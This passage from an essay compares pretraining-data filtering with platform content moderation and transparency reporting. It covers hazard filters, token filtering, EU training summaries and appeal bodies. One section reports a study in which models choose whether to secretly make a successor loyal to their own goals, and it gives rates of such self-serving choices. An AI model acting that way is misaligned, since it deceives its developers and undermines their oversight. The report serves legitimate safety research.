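| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability, measured as the average of four standard tests. On the second version of the hazard test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the first version, they still scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned some tricks for multiple-choice questions.

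The filter that used the classifier throughout was about as effective as the blocklist alone, even though it kept many documents that the blocklist would have removed, so removing those documents achieved very little. A developer who measures only the hazard score could easily miss this, because the cruder blocklist scores about as well.

The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the missing subject, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. They could still answer questions when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. Filtering therefore offers less protection if a model can search for papers, although the person asking could then have found the paper without the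 model.

### Weapons and hacking at two companies

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe similar experiments at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used versions of Claude to write harmless and harmful ones.

The best classifier on this test was a large model with written rules in its prompt. It had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but it was too expensive to run on all the data. The researchers instead scanned the data with a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

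They also tried adding the large model as a second step. Surprisingly, the language model trained on this data did slightly better on the hazard test than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier that comes first on a test set can still make a poor filter, which is a risk for any developer who filters with a written rubric.

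Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the hazard test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic reports. The model showed no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt its performance in chemistry and biology. Even the unfiltered model did only a little better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter would lower the score of a model that knows the subject well.

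Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, but kept the general coding tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that security material in the model's later training had, as a side effect, made it better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot made the cuts after the initial pretraining, so this method is related to pretraining filtering but is not strictly an example of it.

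The cuts had a modest effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the ability to attack software probably comes with the ability to write it, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

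### Removing words instead of pages

All of these filters remove whole documents or tasks, so a harmless article can be removed because of one paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. The equivalent on a platform would be hiding a few words of a post and leaving the rest up.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. To identify medical tokens, a classifier read the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. They replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder. In a milder version, the model could still read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them.

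The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Matching the largest model with hidden tokens would take about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train it. Matching the largest model with whole documents removed would take about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but not in other subjects.

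Across the thresholds the researchers tested, token filtering consistently did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. One of their sample documents is about water-saving indoor farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove the mentions of bacteria and keep the text about farming.

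But a more effective filter also does more damage if its target is too broad. The models in this experiment lost nearly all medical knowledge, as intended. If a developer tried to filter out dangerous virology and its classifier also flagged ordinary vaccine advice, the model could lose that advice just as thoroughly. Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering become more effective as models grow, so the same mistake might harm a large model more than a small one.

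They also found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if the developer lowers its threshold and has enough computing power. Accepting more false positives may be reasonable for a developer worried about weapons, though the people whose text is wrongly removed have no say in the decision.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. EleutherAI suggests this is because knowledge is precise and comes from few documents. A model that was never trained on a particular laboratory method is unlikely to produce it. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to recognize insults to avoid them. This would also explain why Maini and colleagues' models became slightly easier to misuse when they were trained on only the safest pages.

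Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation, based on training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. It may only have had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. Toxic text lacks this signal because it mostly consists of words that the model has also seen in harmless text.

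This shortcut left the filtered models poor at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could hardly teach them to discuss one and refuse the other. Using a document filter instead produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Text about AI offers another test of whether filtering can change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about treacherous machines teach models to behave treacherously. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which served the AI at the expense of its developers or users. In one scenario, the model must choose whether to secretly make its successor loyal to its own goals.

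For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI, including stories about sinister computers such as HAL 9000. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly or well in situations like those in the test. To check whether the effect would carry over, they used a second group of questions, based on textbooks, for which they wrote no such documents.

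| Pretraining data | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which doesn't quite fit the idea that it works only for knowledge. Adding good examples helped far more, and a model with both did about as well as one with only the examples. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data, so a developer who adds good examples can keep all of that text with little or no harm to the model's behaviour.

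After post-training, the model that had read the bad examples made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one, much as the 4chan model became less toxic after treatment. The model with good examples still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

### Whose text goes missing?

The newer filters improve on C4's word list because most of them target narrower subjects and the researchers tested what their models had lost. But those tests cover subjects such as law, physics and biology, and wouldn't reveal whether a filter had removed most of what doctors in one country have written. Researchers would have to test for that directly, as a team at DeepMind did for minority dialects.

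EleutherAI came closest to auditing what its filter removed. It printed two random examples of removed text from each of six sources in the final training stage. All twelve were removed by the more careful filter, which used a classifier as well as the blocklist. They include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a news report about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to stop others from copying software. EleutherAI concludes that its filters probably have high false positive rates.

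The paper's other figures imply that roughly one in nine of the documents the blocklist removed was a real target, if the classifier's ratings are about right. When EleutherAI set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be targets, the filter removed 0.94% of the main data, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. In tests, 44% of the documents the blocklist flagged were real targets, but over a third of the test documents were targets to begin with, and targets are much rarer on the web.

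The remaining removals are unlikely to be spread evenly across fields. EleutherAI found that papers on medicine, public health and virology were common among the removed documents. Its blocklist includes "microcephaly", a birth defect, and *Aedes albopictus*, a mosquito. A health department page warning pregnant travellers about Zika could easily contain both, and the cruder filter would then remove it.

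EleutherAI's test of harmless biology would probably not reveal such losses. It covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous subjects. That makes sense for measuring damage to unrelated knowledge, but it excludes the harmless knowledge most at risk.

Infectious diseases are also more common in some countries than others, so a filter for dangerous biology might remove more writing from and about Sierra Leone than Norway, even if it treated every page about Ebola alike. One passage EleutherAI removed was a news article about deadly viruses that discussed the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. EleutherAI reports its removals by source but not by country, author or language. It trained its classifier only on English text, and the researchers suspect that this caused some of the mistakes on translation exercises,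 such as removing a passage about drought monitoring in English and French.

In computer security, the same text often helps both attackers and defenders. A report on a software flaw can help a criminal exploit it and a hospital's technicians repair it. Maier relays Moonshot's argument that open models help people check old code for flaws, but neither Maier nor Constantin gives a figure for how the cuts affected this work. A fair assessment would include a defensive test as well as the hacking test.

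Tice and colleagues used the filter for text about AI in research, and their results favour adding text over removing it. But a company that removed unfavourable writing about AI from its training data would also remove criticism of its own industry. A platform that deleted complaints about social media would face an outcry, even if it had a good safety reason.

Researchers could check for all of these patterns by randomly sampling removed and kept documents, recording each one's field, country and language, and comparing how often a filter removes harmless text from each group. EleutherAI has withheld the documents it removed, out of caution, but its filtering code and the web dataset it filtered are public. Another team could rerun the filter and count how many health pages from West Africa it removes.

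## What do transparency reports measure, and do labs publish anything similar?

EleutherAI published the share of documents that its biology filter removed, which outsiders can use to estimate how often the filter was wrong. Large platforms regularly publish similar figures in *transparency reports*, which describe how much they removed, on what grounds, and how appeals were decided. Companies have been writing these reports for more than fifteen years, and some of the numbers in them are much less informative than they seem.

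### From government requests to enforcement counts

In April 2010 Google published a map of government requests to remove content or hand over users' data, covering the second half of 2009. Brazil led both counts, partly because Google's social network Orkut was very popular there. China had only a question mark, because its officials treat censorship demands as state secrets. The map was therefore a very poor guide to which countries censored the most.

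The map left out removals that Google made on its own initiative, and platforms only began to count such removals properly in 2018. YouTube reported that April that it had removed about 8.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2017. Facebook followed in May with its first enforcement report. In the first quarter of 2018, it had acted on 2.5 million pieces of hate speech and 21 million pieces of adult nudity and sexual activity. It also estimated that people saw adult nudity or sexual activity in 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views.

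The same month, a group of civil society organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, which call on platforms to provide numbers, notice and appeal. Under "numbers", a platform should report how many posts it removed and accounts it suspended, broken down by rule, format, location and who flagged the content. A revision in 2021 added figures on appeals and reinstatements. The original list did not include an error rate, so a platform could meet it in full without disclosing any mistakes.

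### Six measures

Most reports now draw on the same few measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Items removed | Number of posts the platform took down under a rule |
| Proactive rate | Share of those posts that the platform found before a user reported them |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of all views that were of rule-breaking content, including content nobody caught |
| Appeals | Number of removals that users contested |
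| Restorations | Number of posts the platform put back |
| Error rate | Share of removals that were wrong (100% minus precision) |

Items removed is the easiest to count and the hardest to interpret. It depends on how much people post, how much of it is harmful, and how well the filter works:

*items removed = posts × (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false positive rate)*

Suppose users post 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 are harmful. The platform removes half of the harmful items and wrongly removes 0.1% of the harmless ones. In the next quarter, removals rise by 50%. The table lists three possible reasons.

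| What changed | Items removed | Removed correctly | Harmful items left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,990 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| More abuse (16,000 harmful items) | 8,984 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Better detection (80% caught) | 8,990 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| More mistakes (0.4% of harmless items removed) | 8,960 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The number of removals is almost identical whether the cause is more abuse, better detection or more mistaken removals. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs an error rate, which shows whether mistakes increased, and an estimate of how much abuse remains, which distinguishes more abuse from better detection.

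Facebook's hate speech figures for 2020 had this problem. AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled* reports that removals on Instagram also rose, from about 808,000 posts in the first quarter to 3.3 million in the second. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, credited better automatic detection. The proactive rate for hate speech on Facebook supports his explanation, since it had risen to 95% from 24% in the company's earliest figures. But Facebook did not publish the prevalence of hate speech until that November, so in August nobody outside the company could rule out a real rise in abuse. Outsiders also couldn't rule out a rise in mistaken removals, because the proactive rate doesn't measure them.

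The number of posts restored on appeal is a minimum for the number removed by mistake. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 40,000 users appeal and 15,000 get their posts back, dividing restorations by removals gives an error rate of 1.5%, but the true rate is 10%. A platform could also lower the number of restorations by making its appeal form harder to find.

### What Meta's latest figures establish

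Meta now publishes a direct estimate of its error rate. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company put precision worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which it summarised as about one wrong removal in ten. It also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

Both figures can be true, but they leave very different impressions. Meta counts "hundreds of billions" of items posted in the quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Its statement is therefore consistent with up to 200 million wrong removals in three months, or more if people posted more. The smaller percentage mostly reflects the volume of harmless posts that Meta had no reason to remove.

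A global average can also hide a poor result in one area. Suppose 95% of removals are of easily recognised material, and 92% of those are correct. The other 5% are for hate speech, and only half of those are correct. Overall precision is still about 90%. The dialect speakers and activists in the earlier sections would need the figure for hate speech, preferably by language. "Correct" also means correct under Meta's rules, so removals under the old ban on "shaheed" would have counted as successes.

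The precision figures do reveal new faults. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very short time in the fourth quarter of 2025. If Meta had published only its total removals, readers might have mistaken the bug for a burst of successful enforcement.

Meta's claims about progress are harder to assess. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% after it began trying to reduce over-enforcement. Social Media Today objected that a platform that enforces less will make fewer mistakes anyway. If Meta had cut removals from 1,000,000 to 250,000 and one in ten was wrong both times, its mistakes would have fallen by 75% with no gain in accuracy. Readers need precision figures from before and after the change to know how much accuracy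 improved, and Meta only began to publish global precision later that year.

Prevalence is the best check on whether less enforcement did harm. Meta estimates it by taking a sample of views and having reviewers label them. On Facebook, the estimate for violent and graphic content has risen a good deal:

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
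| Early 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Late 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | For the rise in the third quarter, mainly changes to reviewer training and review |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Events in the world |

The first two figures come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the last two from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Together they suggest that violent content roughly tripled in a year and a half, but some of that rise is probably an effect of measurement. Reviewers who become better at spotting violations will find more of them in an unchanged sample, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier rise in the same category to more accurate labelling. Nobody can say how much of the tripling is due to measurement unless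 Meta relabels an old sample under the new training.

By contrast, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. But the company had also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the same model, or a similar one, removes posts and labels the sample, it will tend to miss the same violations both times. Reported prevalence would then fall even if people saw as much nudity as before. Developers run the same risk when they grade a language model with the classifier that filtered its training data. Meta could show whether this happened by publishing human labels for part of the sample.

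### The EU's removal database

The European Union's Digital Services Act made much of this reporting mandatory. Platforms must publish how much they moderate, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. This breakdown comes closer to what speakers of minority languages need than Meta's global average does, but it doesn't have to cover Arabic or Hebrew.

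Platforms must also send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, with the reason and whether software was involved. The Commission opened a public database of these records in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. The platforms followed the database's structure only in part. The Commission was partly responsible, because its categories didn't always fit what the platforms needed to report.

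Even if the records were perfectly consistent, researchers couldn't use them to answer the main question of whether platforms removed the right posts, because the database doesn't contain the posts. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech but can't read them to see whether they were hateful.

The Commission introduced standard templates for the periodic reports, and companies first had to use them for reports due in early 2026. Uniform categories should make platforms easier to compare, but they don't make an individual company's error rate more accurate.

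AI companies have begun to file these reports too. Anthropic published one for May to December 2025 that covers some features of its chatbot service, Claude.ai. It counts moderation, enforcement and complaints, but does not cover training data. OpenAI published a report for 2025 that defines its key terms, explains its method and describes the limits on comparing its figures. Both companies therefore publish this kind of report about content on their services, but not about the text they filter out of pretraining.

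### The EU's summary of training content

The nearest legal equivalent for training data is in another European law, the AI Act. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

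Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so most of the questions concern what went into the data. The Commission also hopes that businesses building on a model will use the completed summary to assess how diverse the data is, and so protect people from discrimination. The form has no questions about what filters remove from each language or group, though this second purpose would justify them.

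The form covers the size of the data only after filtering, and only in very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. A company that discarded a tenth of its text could tick the same box as one that discarded nine tenths.

The form has a box near the end for the removal of illegal content. The Commission asks for a "general description of measures taken" and gives blocklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets or details of their internal practices. The question covers only content illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and the Commission expressly excludes methods for selecting data to make a model more capable.

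The sexual health clinic's page from the earlier section is legal everywhere in the EU. If a company's adult-content or quality filter removes it, the company can fill in the box truthfully and completely without mentioning the filter. The form would also leave out nearly all the losses researchers have documented, including African American English and pages about same-sex marriage, because hardly any of that text is illegal.

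Another question could have helped indirectly, because a company that runs its own crawler must answer it by listing the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Researchers could then check whether any large sites they expected to see were missing, such as a national newspaper or a forum for gay teenagers. An absence wouldn't prove that a filter removed the site, since the owner may have blocked the crawler, but researchers would know which sites to investigate.

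### What five summaries disclose

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google writes that it filtered for safety and quality, and that the process "may involve" removing content that is pornographic, violent or in breach of laws on child sexual abuse material. A second summary with the same title (2026), for Gemma 4, uses the same wording.

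Google's wording had been slightly firmer when no law required it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says the process "involves" this filtering "on a case-by-case basis". The change to "may" leaves readers unsure whether Google filtered violent text at all. If it did, they can't tell whether "violent" covers a gory short story, a news report from a war or a survivor's account of an assault.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has more about methods. OpenAI's measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The distinction is useful because hash-matching rarely removes anything harmless, whereas keyword rules have a poor record. But OpenAI doesn't disclose the keywords or the share of text that each method removed.

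The answer in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is one unconditional sentence that lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic also gives more detail about languages than Google does, naming Basque and Breton among the smaller ones in its data. Neither company reports what share of each language its filters removed.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for version 1.5 of Apertus, is far more informative. The institute removed toxic documents with a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, an open multilingual model. This went beyond the question, because plenty of toxic text is legal. The summary links to the classifier's training data, the collection of old books and newspapers that Arnett and colleagues scored, and to public code for preparing the pretraining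 data. It gives no removal rate or error rate, but outsiders can work out the removal rate by running the code, and could estimate the error rate by labelling a sample of the removed documents.

| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Wording on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | Filtering "may involve" pornographic, violent or abusive content |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | The same |
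| Apertus 1.5 | 14 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Named classifier with public training data |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | "filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Keywords, hash-matching and classifiers that "may" have been used |

The dates suggest that the threat of fines had some effect. Companies are supposed to publish a summary by the day a model goes on the market, but Google's came months late. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By contrast, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra was ready a day before the model.

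### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin finds and grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method, which has 242 checks. Thirty concern the document as a whole, such as how easy it is to find, and 17 concern data processing, including the removal of illegal content. The checks combine into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

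In January 2026, an exhaustive search found five training data summaries. By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The companies with the most resources to prepare summaries scored lower than several small open developers. Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Google's two summaries received C+ and C, GPT-6 Astra C+ and D+, and Claude Opus 5 C and D+.

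Size is only part of the explanation, since open developers have less to lose from disclosure. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* points out that open-source developers were also ahead among the first five summaries. A group that has already released its datasets can fill in much of the form by listing their names.

In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found problems with most of the summaries. None of the companies had listed the specific websites they crawled, although the form requires it. Many used conditional phrases such as "may use". The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for its Grok model mentioned neither child sexual abuse material nor any relevant measure. The Lab concluded that most companies were trying to "box-tick" their way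 out of compliance.

The grades are useful for comparing how fully companies answered the Commission's questions, but they don't cover anything the Commission didn't ask about. A company could earn an A+ for describing its filter precisely, even if the filter removed half of all harmless text in Bengali.

### Other requirements and scores

Since January 2026, California's training data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. This requirement is more relevant to filtering than the EU's because it also covers filters for lawful text. But developers don't have to report how much text they removed or how often their filters were wrong, so "to improve quality and safety" would probably be a sufficient statement of purpose.

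OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is similarly general. It describes the data for OpenAI's systems collectively, as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, and mentions steps to reduce personal information. Readers can't use it to compare two models or two filters.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. It has no legal force and relies on publicity. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

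The index rewards companies for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google a point for naming its crawlers and explaining how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic a point for describing how it acquires data, based on a passage in the Claude 4 system card. Both points are deserved, but a company that fully disclosed a terrible filter would also score well. This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of quality.

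The AI Office can demand information from model providers that the public doesn't see. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, it sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler describes the requests as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents in order.

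The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, so an employee could report a summary that misdescribes a filter. According to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites the news site Euractiv, the office is already investigating whether companies' summaries comply. It could force companies to replace "may include" with a statement of what they did. Making them publish a removal rate would be harder, because the Commission's form requires only a general description, though the Commission has said it will revise the form if experience shows a need.

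### Do counts invite box-ticking?

Some critics would object to asking labs for any of these numbers, because companies tend to put as little effort as possible into producing the figures a regulator requests. Volume figures are especially easy to produce without changing anything else.

Germany's 2017 law on illegal posts required platforms to report how many complaints they received. For the first half of 2018, Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000, while Facebook reported complaints about only 1,704 posts. Facebook's count was low because the company had put the legal complaint form where few people found it and left out complaints made through its ordinary reporting tools. In 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for the incomplete report.

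A target for removals would be even worse. A lab that wanted to look responsible could lower its threshold for removing text and announce that it had removed twice as much harmful text, when most of the additional text was harmless. EleutherAI's blocklist would have done well against such a target, although only about one in nine of the documents it removed was what the researchers were looking for.

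The objection is a good reason not to ask for removal counts alone. It applies much less to error rates based on random samples, because a company that samples and labels honestly can lower its error rate only by improving the filter. A sample of 1,000 removed pages is enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points. A company could still cheat by labelling its own sample generously, so outsiders would need to see the pages.

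Outsiders could check a lab's removals more easily than a platform's. When Facebook removes a post, the public usually can no longer see it, but a page that a lab drops from its training data normally stays online, and often in Common Crawl as well. The lab could publish the addresses of 1,000 randomly chosen pages it removed, name the filter that removed each one, and let anyone judge the decisions. It would have to leave out illegal material, hazardous research and pages that expose private individuals, but it could safely list the clinic's page.

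### Platform measures and their data equivalents

The table pairs each platform measure with the closest equivalent for a pretraining filter.

| Platform measure | Nearest equivalent for training data | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Documents removed by each filter | Open developers, such as those of Olmo 3 for the main steps and BigScience by language; not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic in their EU summaries |
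| Proactive rate | None, since users don't report pages to a filter | Nobody |
| Prevalence | Harmful share of the text that a model trains on | No large lab in its EU summary; outsiders can estimate it for open datasets |
| Appeals | Requests to put a page back | Nobody |
| Restorations | Pages returned to the next version of a dataset after a filter is corrected | Nobody |
| Error rate | Share of removed documents that were harmless | Researchers, for a few filters and usually on small test sets |
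| Error rate by language | The same, for each language or dialect | Researchers, for a few English dialects |
| Database of decisions | List of removed documents with the filter responsible | Nobody in full; C4 and FineWeb2 exist in versions from before some filters, so outsiders can reconstruct part of it |

Prevalence would probably be the most informative addition, and measuring it need not take much work. A view on a platform corresponds to one pass over a page during training. Olmo 3's developer repeated its best pages up to seven times, so it would have to count a harmful page among them up to seven times.

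Suppose a developer draws 100,000 pages in this way and finds that 100 are harmful. The estimate is 0.1%, with a margin of error from about 0.08% to 0.12%. Mendu and colleagues had a language model label three million pages, so a large lab could easily label 100,000. But a model that wrongly flags just one harmless page in a thousand would add about 100 false alarms to the 100 real cases and double the estimate. People would have to check the flagged pages, about 200 in this example, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many harmful pages the model had missed.

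## Who can find and correct a wrong removal?

Until April 2018, Facebook users could appeal the loss of a profile, page or group, but most could not contest the removal of a single post. The company then introduced appeals for single posts, starting with those removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. It promised that a person would review each appeal, usually within a day.

An appeal works better if the user knows what to argue against. The woman who quoted a slur from the bus would defend her post differently depending on whether Facebook thought it was hate speech or bullying. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* recounts how the Board pressed Meta on this in several cases. Since 2024, Meta has told users which specific policy it thinks they broke. It also lets them explain a post when they appeal. In February 2024, it received more than 7 million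 appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and 80% of the people appealing added context. The woman could explain that the slur was aimed at her, which a classifier might not have been able to tell.

Her explanation helps only if a person or program can assess it properly. Meta has promised that a person will make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. By July, wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). A second program can correct the first if it gets better evidence, but a similar program with the same evidence will probably repeat the mistake.

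### The Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in April 2018 that Facebook might need something "almost like a Supreme Court", and that November he announced an independent body to hear appeals. For *The Facebook Oversight Board*, Klonick followed the team that designed it. She considers several motives for creating it, from goodwill to having someone else to blame for unpopular decisions. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling.

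The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require users to exhaust Meta's own appeals before turning to the Board. Staff then prepare cases for a selection committee of Board members, which chooses by majority vote. Before the committee decides, Meta's lawyers check the shortlist and, according to the Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), can exclude ineligible cases, such as those that could expose someone to criminal liability. A panel of five members, at least one from the region most affected, hears each standard case. The whole Board reviews the draft decision and aims to publish within 90 days.

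The Board's decisions about individual posts are binding. Facebook (2020) committed to carrying them out within seven days and to considering whether to apply them to identical posts in a similar context. Recommendations about rules or software are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that 74% of its 317 recommendations have been implemented, are in progress, or describe things Meta says it already does. Published evidence confirmed full or partial implementation for only about a third.

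The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta had already admitted its mistake and the Board issued only a short summary decision. The Board says in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) that it cannot hear every appeal and gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

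The Oversight Board can't do much for the average person whose post was wrongly removed, but one case can expose a fault that affects thousands. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software removes every new copy. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. In 2022, the Board found that 215 people had appealed the removals and 98% of them had won, but each successful appeal restored only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta has since set up a system to detect sudden rises in wrongly matched content.

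This is the platform mistake most like a bad entry on a pretraining blocklist. One wrong line repeatedly removes harmless material, and someone has to look at the pattern of removals to find it.

### Dispute bodies in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a member state, at no charge, and platforms must tell them about this option. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) counts nine such bodies. Platforms cover the costs and must engage in good faith, but they don't have to follow the rulings.

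One of the nine, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. It could review the content in nearly 3,000 of these cases, and of those, it overturned the platform's decision in 59%.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overturned |
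|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
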